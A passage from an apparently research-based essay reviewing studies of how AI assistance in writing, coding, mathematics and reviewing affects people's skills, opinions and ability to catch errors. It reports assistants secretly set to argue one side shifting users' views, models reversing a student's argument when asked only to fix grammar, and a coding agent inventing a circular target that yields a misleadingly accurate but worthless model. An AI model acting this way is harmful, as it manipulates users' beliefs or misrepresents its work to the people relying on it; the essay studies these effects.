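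The students made fairly small changes that took their essays in different directions, while all three models made larger changes that moved the essays in much the same direction. Abdulhai and colleagues also measured how much each revision changed the mix of words, with 0 meaning no change. Human revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku, which changed the essays least of the three models, averaged 0.48, and many of GPT-5 mini's revisions scored above 0.7. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models removed between 31 and 56 percent of the pronouns.

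Some edits changed the argument. One student had written that the cars' perks did not outweigh their cons, so "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude Haiku, asked to correct the grammar, kept the conclusion but reversed the reason for it, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It also deleted "perhaps" and added a clause about eventually reaping the cars' advantages.

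This comparison has weaknesses. The expert's comments asked for more than grammatical corrections, so they conflicted with the instruction to fix only grammar. That conflict can't fully explain the large changes, because the models also made large changes without the comments. The measure of direction used text embeddings, which reflect style as well as meaning, so a large shift does not always mean a new argument. The students also had no chance to reject the edits. A careful writer might have caught the reversed sentence, but Röttger's writers usually made no changes even though they could edit freely.

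Röttger's study also gives evidence on how much of the writing a person should do first. The table shows how far readers' impressions moved, on average across 20 qualities, depending on what the AI was given to work from.

| What the writer gave the AI | Average shift (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| A rating of agreement | 10.5 |
| A list of reasons | 10.2 |
| A full paragraph to "improve" | 6.0 |
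| A full paragraph to "rewrite" | 4.8 |

Supplying the reasons prevented hardly any more distortion than supplying a single number, while writing the whole paragraph first cut the distortion roughly in half. These results are a problem for the advice to do the thinking and delegate the drafting. Human plans preserved variety in Li's story-writing chains, but a list of reasons gives little indication of how strongly someone holds a view, so the AI has to decide how strongly to express it when it chooses the words.

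AI can also comment on a text without rewriting it. *Large Language Model in Creative Work* (Chen and Chan, 2024) compared this with AI drafting in an experiment where experts and non-experts wrote advertising copy. Some worked without AI. Others used a language model either as a "ghostwriter" that produced the main text or as a "sounding board" that gave feedback on what the person had written. Chen and Chan then ran the advertisements on social media and counted the clicks.

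Comments helped non-experts write more effective advertisements, and brought the content closer to that of the experts' advertisements. Ghostwriting, in which people started from the model's draft, gave non-experts no significant benefit and made the experts' advertisements worse. The analysis of the texts suggested that people anchored on the draft and stayed too close to it. This hurt experts more because the draft displaced better copy that they could have written themselves.

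This is some of the best evidence for having people write the first draft, because the clicks came from real audiences who did not care how the text was written. It does not settle whether the model's comments build skill, since the clicks measured what people achieved with its help. The value of feedback also depends on who acts on it. Chen and Chan's non-experts made the changes themselves, whereas in Li's chains the AI decided which human comments to follow.

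### Prose that grows more alike

People worried that writing tools make prose more uniform before ChatGPT existed. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier studies in which people who wrote with suggestions produced shorter, more predictable texts and used more standard phrases. Newer models can suggest whole thoughts, so they can influence what people write about as well as how they phrase it.

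For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write four short texts in English. Three were about a favourite food, celebrity, and festival or holiday, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. About half the participants saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed. The suggestions for food often began with pizza or sushi, and those for festivals with Christmas.

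Indian participants relied on the suggestions more, with AI supplying about 53 percent of their text, compared with 42 percent for Americans. They also altered suggestions in slightly more of their texts. Both groups finished about a third faster, but the Indians gained less speed from each suggestion they accepted. Agarwal and colleagues found that texts became more alike within each country and that the Indians' writing became more like the Americans'. Beyond choosing subjects such as pizza, some Indian participants described their own food and festivals as if from a Western point of view.

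Agarwal and colleagues had not told the model to favour American topics, but in a preliminary check it did so by default. It switched to Indian suggestions once the text mentioned something Indian, so someone who types "Diwali" gets different help from someone who pauses after "my favourite festival is". A few of the writer's own words may be enough to steer a suggestion, though not necessarily the style of what follows. The study required texts of only 50 words, and people may write with more care when they have more to say.

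In Röttger's study, writers also came across as more alike when they used AI, differing less from one another on 22 of the 29 qualities that readers judged. The AI changed weaker writing most. Writers who seemed unusually unsure in their own paragraphs gained about 18 points in apparent confidence, while those who already seemed very confident gained fewer than three.

This levelling may help people whose hesitant writing hides a good argument, or who write in a second language. But it also removes information. A transport director who reads ten memos may want to know which analysts have doubts, and she learns less if every memo sounds equally sure. The analysts can restore some of this by stating their doubts, if they notice that the draft has removed them.

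### Writing assistants with a slant

An assistant can also influence what the writer believes. Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early large language model, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side. Everyone then answered a survey about social media.

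People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue in its favour, and people whose assistant opposed it were twice as likely to argue against it. In the survey, 45 percent of people with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote alone. The shift in survey answers was small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation in each direction.

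Most participants did not just accept the assistant's suggestions. They wrote 63 percent of their sentences without using any of its words, yet even people who spent four to six minutes on the task wrote more in the direction of its slant. Only 10 percent of people who agreed with the assistant, and 30 percent of those who disagreed, said its suggestions were unbalanced.

Jakesch and colleagues could not tell whether participants had learned new arguments or had persuaded themselves by writing them down. A later experiment with 2,582 people by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, which Fourie discusses, helps to separate these explanations. Slanted suggestions moved participants' attitudes by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. The same arguments had less effect when people read them as fixed text, a difference Williams-Ceci and colleagues attribute to people having written in support of a position.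 Neither warning people in advance nor telling them afterwards measurably reduced the shift.

In both experiments, the researchers chose the assistant's slant. An ordinary assistant may lean less strongly, or in different directions on different questions, but its users would have the same trouble noticing. Jakesch and colleagues measured attitudes soon after the writing task, so some of the shift may have faded later. They did not ask participants for their opinions beforehand, because stating a view might have committed them to it. That possibility should be tested separately, because if writing down a position makes people harder to sway, the analyst could protect her judgment by recording her view of free buses before she opens the assistant.

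### Essays and brain activity

In the most widely publicised study of AI drafting, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025), 54 people wrote short essays in three sessions. One group used ChatGPT, another used a search engine, and the third had no tools. The researchers recorded the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp and used the recordings to estimate connectivity, or how closely activity in different parts of the brain was coordinated.

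Brain connectivity was strongest in people who wrote essays without tools, weaker in those who used a search engine and weakest in those who used ChatGPT. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users had trouble quoting from the essay they had just written, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. ChatGPT users also felt less ownership of their essays. Eighteen people returned for a fourth session and switched conditions. Those who switched from ChatGPT to no tools showed weaker connectivity than people practised in writing without tools.

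The quotation result is the easiest to interpret, since people remember little of a text they did not compose. The brain recordings are more ambiguous, because lower connectivity while AI writes an essay may mean only that the person is doing less. Kosmyna and colleagues asked journalists not to describe their findings as brain damage, but Abdulhai and colleagues cite the study as demonstrating "neurological changes", which readers could take to mean lasting ones.

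The fourth session comes closest to an unaided test, but only nine participants had switched from ChatGPT to writing alone. This was their first time writing unaided in the study, while the comparison group had already done it three times. Their weaker connectivity could therefore reflect unfamiliarity with the task rather than lost ability. In a comment on the study, Stankovic and colleagues also questioned its sample size and its analysis of the brain signals, and pointed to inconsistencies in its reported results.

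None of the groups in that study used AI for only one stage of the work. *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-efficacy* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separated help with ideas from help with sentences. But its pilot had 13 participants, only two of them in the ideas-only group, and measured confidence instead of skill.

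## Letting AI write the code or solve the problem

It is easier to measure how much people lose by relying on AI for code and mathematics than for opinion essays, because the answers are easier to mark. In randomized experiments with programmers, adults recruited online and secondary-school students, researchers let some participants use AI, then took it away and counted how many questions everyone got right. In all three groups, people who had used an ordinary AI assistant did worse without it than people who had never had one.

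### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers learning Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for asynchronous programming. An asynchronous program starts a slow job, such as fetching a record, and does other work while it waits. All participants used Python at least once a week and had tried AI coding assistants, but none had used Trio.

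After a short warm-up without AI, participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. They had to write a timer that printed each passing second while other parts of the program ran, and then a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones. Everyone got written instructions and could search the web. Half of them, chosen at random, also had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and would write the whole solution if asked. Shen and Tamkin told everyone to work as fast as they could.

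Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI. The questions tested concepts, asked what a piece of code does, or asked participants to find and diagnose errors. Shen and Tamkin chose these abilities because people need them to supervise AI, and left out writing code because anyone can look up the syntax. Programmers need to be able to read code to judge whether to accept it, and to debug it to learn why it fails.

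The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the unaided group 67 percent, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The gap was about three-quarters of a standard deviation (d = 0.738, p = 0.010). Shen and Tamkin describe it as a score 17 percent lower, but they mean percentage points. Relative to the unaided group, the AI group did about a quarter worse. (The raw difference they report, 4.15 points out of 27, comes to 15 percentage points, so the exact size is slightly uncertain.)

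The AI group gained little time in return. They finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.391), though all of them completed both tasks and four of the 26 unaided programmers did not. Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. Other studies have found larger time savings, mostly in laboratories. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 studies of programmers' productivity published between 2022 and 2025. It found a gain of 0.73 standard deviations in laboratory experiments, but no significant gain in companies (0.19) or open-source projects (0.01). Current tools may save more time than those studied.

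The gap in quiz scores was widest on the debugging questions and narrowest on reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the unaided group had more practice with errors. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, while the median programmer with AI ran into one. Some were typing mistakes, but others came from misunderstanding Trio. For example, programmers who forget to make the program wait for a job's result get a warning. To clear it, they have to learn how Trio handles waiting, which the quiz also tested. Shen and Tamkin's explanation is plausible, but they had not planned to compare scores by question type.

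The blogger jenniferplusplus, in *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"*, argues that the comparison was unfair. Participants worked in a browser-based interview platform that apparently lacked code completion, so the assistant made up for the lack of a tool programmers normally have. In a pilot, only 60 percent of the unaided group finished in time, and several struggled with ordinary Python syntax. Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints before the main study, but the unaided group still had poorer tools and probably felt more time pressure.

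These handicaps probably made the AI look more useful for speed than it would be in a normal workplace. They seem less likely to have raised the unaided group's quiz scores, unless the extra struggle taught that group something, which is close to Shen and Tamkin's own explanation. The blogger's other complaint, that a quiz taken minutes after a task is a poor test of learning, is more serious, and Anthropic acknowledges that the quiz may not predict longer-term skill.

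### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 people in the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| What people did | People | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly had AI fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked a question or two, then had AI write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
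| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The people who delegated evaluation scored lowest and were the slowest. They asked the assistant why their code failed or whether it was right, sometimes 15 times. The seven people who asked only about concepts delegated some of the research but did the execution and evaluation themselves. They made many errors and fixed them without help, but finished sooner than everyone except those who had AI write most or all of the code.

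The two people with the highest scores had the AI write all the code, then asked about it until they understood it. If a larger study found the same, that would be evidence against the view that people have to write code themselves to learn from it. In the recordings, nine people pasted the AI's code and nine retyped it by hand. The second group took longer but scored about the same, which suggests that typing the code doesn't itself help people learn.

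However, participants chose how to use the assistant, so these results can't establish that their choices affected their quiz scores. Thirty-eight of the 52 programmers had already used asyncio, a better-known Python library for the same purpose. Someone who knew asyncio could ask a precise question about how Trio differs from it, and might have done well on the quiz without AI. Someone who understood very little had more reason to paste in one error message after another. In that case, poor understanding would have led to the debugging requests rather than resulted from them.

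The 12 people with the three more successful approaches averaged about 69 percent, slightly more than the unaided group, while the other 12 averaged about 33 percent. But the 12 successful users may have been the more engaged half of the AI group, whereas the unaided group's average included its less interested or less prepared members. The comparison therefore doesn't show that AI does no harm to people who ask for explanations. Testing that would require assigning people to these approaches at random.

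The blogger jenniferplusplus also doubts that errors explain the learning, since the people who kept asking AI to debug must have seen plenty of errors, yet they learned the least. Shen and Tamkin's explanation could still be right if people learn from an error only when they solve it themselves. That group had four people, too few to settle the question.

### Giving up after ten minutes of help

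A person who loses access to AI may lack the skill to continue, or may be able to continue but stop trying. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) measured both in three randomized experiments. They recruited 1,222 adults in the United States and analysed results from 1,060.

In the first experiment, people worked through 12 fraction problems, which ranged from 5/6 − 1/3 to (5/6 − 1/4) × (3/5 + 1/10). The AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. Liu and colleagues had given it the solution to every problem, so a person could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Anyone could skip a problem at any time, and pay did not depend on the answers. Liu and colleagues treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

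The second experiment repeated the first with some corrections. The third used reading comprehension questions from practice materials for the SAT, an American university admission test, with five questions before the AI was removed and three after. The table shows how people did on the final three problems.

| Experiment | Solved: AI group | Solved: no AI | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
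| 1. Fractions (307 people) | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions (585 people) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading (168 people) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All these differences were statistically significant except the one for skipping in the second experiment (p = 0.239).

The first experiment probably exaggerates the loss. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to remove those who couldn't do fractions, but people with AI could pass this check by copying. This check and a simple attention check removed 41 of the 163 people without AI and only six of the 191 with it, so more of the weak solvers stayed in the AI group. The second experiment screened people with a short test before anyone had AI. Its gap in problems solved is the best estimate for fractions. The gap was six percentage points, or about a fifth of a standard deviation,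 compared with 16 points in the first experiment.

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people gave up sooner. One is that AI changes people's sense of how long a problem should take. After several instant answers, a minute of working with fractions feels slow, and each further use of AI makes unaided work feel harder. The other is that people learn what they can do by struggling with problems and solving them. Someone who has copied a dozen answers has no recent evidence that she could have found them herself, so she may stop early.

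The experiments did not test either explanation, and there are simpler ones. People may have been annoyed when the assistant disappeared. In the second experiment, people without AI also lost a sidebar, but it contained only worked solutions they had already seen, so they would hardly miss it. Participants' pay was also fixed, which made skipping a tedious problem a reasonable choice. Giving up can't explain the whole loss, because in the first experiment the AI group also gave wrong answers to more of the final problems (23 percent, compared with 16 percent for the other group). Lack of practice could explain the extra errors, since people without AI had just worked through a dozen similar problems.

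Practice may also explain why Kumar's participants did no worse when they worked alone after being given answers to word puzzles. Solving one puzzle helps little with the next. Liu and colleagues chose fractions partly because people improve at them with practice, so people who copy the answers miss more learning.

In the second experiment, people in the AI group also reported how they had used it. The 61 percent who had mainly asked for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems and skipped 13 percent. The 27 percent who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent and skipped 5 percent, much like the people who never had AI. The remaining 12 percent, who had not used the assistant, solved 89 percent.

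People who ignored the assistant worked without help, as did the group that had no assistant, yet they solved 12 percentage points more. Ignoring an assistant does not make people better at arithmetic, so they were probably more able or more motivated from the start, even though the groups' scores on the first short test did not differ significantly. The other results may also reflect earlier differences, since the people who asked for answers may have been less able or less motivated.

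### School mathematics with two kinds of tutor

The field experiment in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) avoids this self-selection problem by randomly assigning whole classes to different versions of the AI. It took place in a Turkish secondary school, in four 90-minute sessions that covered about 15 percent of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised, and then they took a test without books or computers. Each test problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both scores counted towards students' grades.

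During practice, some classes had only their books and notes, some also had the plain GPT-4 chatbot, and the rest had the tutoring version that withheld full solutions.

| Average score out of 100 | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28 | 32 |
| Effect of plain chatbot | +14 (48% higher) | −5 (17% lower) |
| Effect of tutor that gave hints | +36 (127% higher) | −0.4 (not significant) |

The 17 percent is a relative fall from a low starting score, so the loss is only about five points on a 100-point scale. But it came from a single practice period on each topic, with grades at stake. Students who had used the tutor thought they had done better on the exam, though they did about as well as students who had only their books.

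The working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, suggests that the plain chatbot did harm because students copied its answers. Their most common message to it was a request for the answer, while students with the tutor increasingly asked for help or submitted their own attempts. The plain chatbot was right only 51 percent of the time when the researchers asked it for answers, but it doesn't seem to have done harm by teaching wrong methods, since students did no worse on exam problems whose practice versions it tended to solve with faulty logic.

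Many of the students apparently delegated evaluation along with execution. They should have been able to spot the chatbot's arithmetic mistakes more easily than its mistakes in method, but both lowered their practice scores by about the same amount.

Unlike the plain chatbot, the tutor gave hints and had the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes, which the teachers had written. The experiment therefore can't fully separate the effect of hints from that of accurate help, although the evidence of copying suggests the hints mattered more. Teachers also had to prepare material for every problem, which nobody does for a programmer or a policy analyst who opens a chatbot at work.

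### Longer use, experienced people and newer models

All three research teams tested people within minutes of taking the AI away, but the loss seems to persist after a short delay. Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, had 55 computer science students complete three small tasks in the programming language C, with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. Students with ChatGPT scored 89 percent on the code, compared with 69 percent for those with web search. On questions about the tasks, the ChatGPT group scored lower, with 41 percent against 53 percent straight afterwards and 39 percent against 52 percent two days later. However, some of the questions were about details of the submitted code. Someone who did not write the code will remember less of it, but may still be able to write the next program.

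Longer practice can also widen a gap in learning. In a three-month trial of chess training described in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning*, some players received automatic AI tips at moments the system chose. Others received the same tips but could also ask for help at any time, including the best next move. Players with only the automatic tips improved by 64 percent, while those who could ask for help improved by 30 percent, and a difference remained weeks after the training ended. Players asked for help sparingly at first, but by the end they were asking for the best move every three or four moves, even though several knew this was bad for them. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show how AI itself affected learning.

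*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) also links AI to less study time and less knowledge, using non-experimental data from millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform over the 11 quarters after ChatGPT's release. Nobody assigned these students to use AI, so the conclusion depends on comparing problems that AI could easily solve with other problems, and supervised work with unsupervised work.

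Other evidence suggests that the harm is not inevitable. *It's Complicated* (2026) cites a study of 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 who learned to program with or without an AI code generator. The generator improved their code during practice, but the two groups' overall scores without it did not differ significantly, either immediately or a week later. The meta-analysis by Maier and colleagues also included ten studies of programming students, with 1,069 participants. When the exam did not allow AI, students who had learned with it did about as well as the others (a difference of −0.06 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.36 to 0.24). When the exam allowed AI, they did much better (a difference of 0.76 standard deviations).

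The results varied widely, so an average near zero may include courses where AI helped and others where it did harm. Most of these studies tested AI as part of ordinary teaching, where students attend lectures and expect an exam, so they have reasons to learn the material whatever tool they use. Shen and Tamkin paid their programmers a flat fee and told them to hurry, conditions closer to those of a busy office than a classroom.

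There is limited evidence on whether experienced people cope better. Anthropic describes Shen and Tamkin's participants as mostly junior, yet 29 of the 52 had been coding for at least seven years. The unaided group scored higher on average at every level of experience, although the least experienced group had only four people. Even an expert has to learn a library that is new to them. In the chess trial, stronger players also asked for too much help. All 216 players had trained for at least a year, as Glessmer (2026) notes in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*.

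These experiments measured failure to learn new skills, so they don't show that experts lose skills they already have. Testing for that would require a different kind of study, such as one that follows competitive programmers over several years. Anthropic suggests that AI may speed up work that people already know how to do while making it harder for them to learn new things. If so, whether a programmer can safely delegate a task may depend on whether they already know how to do it.

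Newer, more accurate models probably won't solve the problem. GPT-4 was wrong about half the time in Bastani's experiment, but its errors were not the main reason students did worse on the exam. Liu's assistant ran on GPT-5 and had the right answer to every problem, and people still did worse afterwards. A better assistant also makes copying more attractive and leaves fewer errors to learn from. Shen and Tamkin expect larger losses with coding agents, which can write and run a program from a short instruction, but they tested only a chat assistant.

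### Who finds the bug

The remaining objection is that some of these skills no longer matter. If AI writes the code, a programmer may not need to know the Python library Trio, just as an accountant no longer needs long division. Liu and colleagues reply that children need fractions to learn algebra, but this does not help an adult decide what to learn about a Python library.

Some skills probably can go. Shen and Tamkin did not even test syntax, and retyping code seemed to teach nothing. Debugging is harder to give up, because somebody has to notice when the program is wrong. Suppose the analyst has AI write a program to estimate how much fare revenue the city would lose if buses were free. Passengers board 9 million times a year and pay 2 each time, except on 2 million free transfers. The program multiplies all the boardings by the fare and returns a loss of 18 million. The correct figure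 is

(9 million − 2 million) × 2 = 14 million

The program runs without an error message, and 18 million looks reasonable. To find the mistake, the analyst has to know that transfers are free, suspect that the program ignores them, and read enough of the code to check. She needs much the same abilities that Shen and Tamkin's quiz tested, applied to her own subject.

The blogger jenniferplusplus thinks people can't realistically find such mistakes by reading, because AI produces too much code. On this view, the only effective safeguard is extensive automated testing, although people still need to understand how the system works. A test that included a passenger who changes buses would help the analyst. If she asks the AI to write the tests too, it may leave out transfers again, and both the program and the tests will seem fine. A second AI system might catch the omission, but she would then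 have two figures, 18 million and 14 million, and would still need to work out which was right.

The objection is therefore strongest when she can check the result fully and easily. She can let AI write a program that sorts a list of bus stops without learning how sorting works, because she can see whether the stops are in order. The objection is weaker when checking the result requires knowing what the program was supposed to do.

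Being able to find a bug does not guarantee that someone will look for one. People taking Shen and Tamkin's quiz knew there were errors to find, but AI code comes with no such notice, so the quiz does not show how well people catch planted errors without a warning. Still, a person who never learned to debug has little chance of finding a bug even when she looks. The analyst could get some practice by calculating the lost revenue for a single route by hand before she asks for the program. She would have to decide how to treat transfers, and would then know to check how the code handles them.

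## When people only check what AI has done

When AI researches, plans and carries out a piece of work, the only stage left to the person is evaluating it. Some workplaces already come close to this. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a report on an AI model for research and engineering, analyses 769 task records from 56 people who helped develop the model. AI agents often proposed the methods and made the revisions, while people made most of the final decisions. Participants rated about a third of the completed tasks as infeasible without AI. People can't check such work by redoing it without AI, which is the same difficulty Bainbridge saw for plant operators. They have to find the errors some other way, and experiments suggest they miss many.

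### Wrong answers to short puzzles

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a puzzle of this type, a ticket and a map cost 11 together, and the ticket costs 10 more than the map. The tempting answer is that the map costs 1, but it costs 0.50.

In the first of three experiments, 359 people each tried seven puzzles in a laboratory, and 238 of them could open a chat with GPT-4o beside each puzzle. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation either way. Participants opened the chat for just over half the puzzles. When they did, they adopted its answer 92.7 percent of the time if it was right and 79.8 percent if it was wrong.

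Shaw and Nave define cognitive surrender as adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little or no scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people keep reasoning. But the experiments recorded people's answers, not their thoughts, so someone who worked hard on a puzzle and reached the same tempting wrong answer the AI gave would also count as having surrendered.

The figure of 79.8 percent also exaggerates the harm. People without AI solved only 45.8 percent of the puzzles, so many of those who followed a wrong answer would have been wrong anyway. When the AI was wrong, people with access solved 31.5 percent, which is 14.3 percentage points lower. That average includes the 47 percent of cases in which they never opened the chat. If the chat affected only people who opened it, their accuracy fell by about

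14.3 / 0.528 ≈ 27 percentage points

On this rough estimate, about one in three people who followed a wrong answer would have solved the puzzle alone.

Access to AI also raised people's confidence, which averaged 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people without AI, although about half of the AI's answers were wrong. Confidence did not fall significantly among people who happened to get more wrong answers. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect, even when the advice was wrong and people had an incentive to be accurate.

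In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Among people who used the chat at least twice, those with the time limit solved 12.1 percent of the puzzles that the AI got wrong, while those without it solved 20.4 percent. In the third experiment, some participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3 percent of the wrong AI answers they saw, while the other participants rejected 20.0 percent.

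| Puzzles solved | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Rewards and feedback raised scores by about 15 points when the AI was wrong and by about 22 points when people had no AI. Even with both, people did much worse with a wrong answer in front of them than they did alone. The comparison is approximate because each person in the third experiment did only one puzzle without AI. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback. Offices can reward accuracy, but they can rarely tell people at once whether each answer was right, and an office that could do so would have little need for a person to check.

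### Professionals and longer tasks

Working in their own field may not make professionals check AI's work more carefully. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group on tasks that resembled their normal work. On 18 tasks that GPT-4 could do well, consultants who had it completed 12.2 percent more tasks, worked 25.1 percent faster and produced better solutions. On a business problem chosen to be beyond GPT-4's ability, they were 19 percent less likely than those without it to reach the right answer.

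That figure appears to mean percentage points, as in MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?*. The problem required consultants to combine a spreadsheet with evidence from interviews. According to Business Data Solutions' summary of the study (2026), 84.5 percent of those without AI got it right, compared with 60.0 and 70.6 percent in the two groups with AI.

The researchers chose a problem that GPT-4 would get wrong, so the result doesn't show how often consultants meet such problems, and newer models may well solve this one. The more lasting difficulty is that AI can do one task and fail at another that a person would find about equally hard. Dell'Acqua and colleagues call this uneven boundary a jagged frontier. Consultants therefore can't tell from how hard a task looks whether the AI's answer needs a close check. Knowing their field did not solve this problem for them, and wrong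 AI readings can mislead radiologists too.

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers for *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025). According to a summary by Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), people with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking, while people with more confidence in their own abilities kept scrutinising its work. The survey relied on self-reports, so it didn't measure how many errors people missed. People who reported less critical thinking may also have been using AI for work that needed less of it.

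In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) observed 20 professionals at a large technology company, who had 30 minutes to work on a task with an AI coding agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The task, which the company had used to assess job applicants, was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The instructions stated that the data did not record who had left.

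Left to itself, the agent invented a substitute. It might, for example, count people as leavers if they worked few hours and attended few meetings, and then train a model to predict these "leavers" from their hours and meetings. Such a model can be right more than 90 percent of the time, but only because it reproduces the agent's own rule, so it doesn't help predict who will resign. Of the 15 participants who submitted a trained model, 11 submitted one with this flaw. None of the 11 noticed, although four had rated their data science skills highly enough for the researchers to class them as experts.

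People who had trusted AI more before the session were more confident in their results (a rank correlation of 0.68) and more satisfied, but their work was no more complete or valid. The study had 20 participants, all from one company, so Ma and colleagues treat their findings as hypotheses to test. Participants also had a time limit that made checking harder, whereas job applicants had several days for the task.

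The participants' accounts of their own involvement were also unreliable. Before the session, seven of the 12 novices said on a five-point scale that they would keep more control than they did, and none said they would keep less. They were describing their usual work, which may partly explain the gap, but it is still a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask people how carefully they supervise AI.

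People who stayed more involved understood their models better (a correlation of 0.73) but finished less of the task (−0.59). Someone who delegates everything except evaluation therefore gets more work to evaluate and may understand it less. Two people had the agents review their own work, and both submitted complete notebooks that contained the flaw.

Some errors were hard to catch even without an AI agent. Participants also reviewed a flawed analysis by themselves, and 70 percent noticed that it wrongly left out people who did not use the tool it was about. But nobody noticed that the text explained what a negative correlation would mean when the result was −0.005, or practically zero. The text stated that nonusers were left out, but catching the correlation error required comparing a claim with the number behind it.

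### Why checking gets harder as AI improves

A better AI makes fewer mistakes, but it can also give people less reason to look for them. Dell'Acqua (2022), in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested this with 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 CVs for a software engineering job. They had to judge applicants only on mathematical ability, which a test had already measured, so Dell'Acqua could score their decisions. Some recruiters worked alone, while others received recommendations from an AI they knew to be perfect, good or weaker.

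Recruiters with higher-quality AI judged applicants less accurately than recruiters with lower-quality AI. They also spent less time on CVs and were more likely to select the recommended candidate automatically. Recruiters with lower-quality AI learned to work with it and improved.

Reduced effort explains only part of the result. The effect came mainly from experienced recruiters, who were more likely to think for themselves and could improve on weak advice. Thinking for themselves hurt them when the AI was perfect, because any departure from its advice was a mistake.

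Dell'Acqua also offers a simple model of why effort falls. Let P be the probability that an applicant is good, given the AI's recommendation. A right decision is worth 1 to the recruiter, and a full check costs C but always reveals the truth. The recruiter then checks only if

C < P < 1 − C

Suppose C is 0.1. If the AI's advice leaves the recruiter 80 percent sure that an applicant is good, checking is worthwhile, and the decision will be right. If a better AI makes the recruiter 95 percent sure, the expected loss from not checking is only 0.05, which is less than C. The recruiter skips the check, so the better AI reduces accuracy from 100 to 95 percent. Only a perfect AI would bring it back to 100. Real checks are imperfect, but Dell'Acqua argues that the same tension remains.

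The recruiter in this example is being sensible. But an employer may lose far more from a bad appointment than the recruiter does, and so would want the check done. Telling recruiters to pay attention would not change their incentives.

It is also harder to stay alert for rare errors, as Bainbridge's operators found with displays on which little happened. Suppose the analyst checks 1,000 figures about buses. The AI got 200 wrong, and she catches 80 percent of those, so she misses 40. A better AI gets only 20 wrong, but after reading page after page of correct figures, she catches only 20 percent of the errors. The finished work now contains 16 errors, fewer than before, even though her checking removed only four instead of 160. She would be worse off only if the remaining errors were more serious, or if she used the time saved to approve many more figures, since at three times the volume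 she would miss 48 errors.

The remaining errors are probably also more plausible, because developers and users can correct the obvious ones most easily. The circular prediction in Ma's study is the kind of mistake that remains, since its high accuracy score made a worthless model look good.

### Questions that slow the checker down

Cognitive forcing tries to restore the missing effort by making people think before they can accept an AI's output. Ghosh and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which forcing people to think reduced overreliance more than showing them the AI's explanations did. People often found the most effective designs the most frustrating. Explanations alone can even increase overreliance, because people take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent.

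Ghosh and colleagues tested cognitive forcing on longer work. They had 214 people review AI plans for five writing tasks, along with the drafts that followed from the plans. Three plans contained a planted error:

- The plan for analysing product reviews had an incorrect step.
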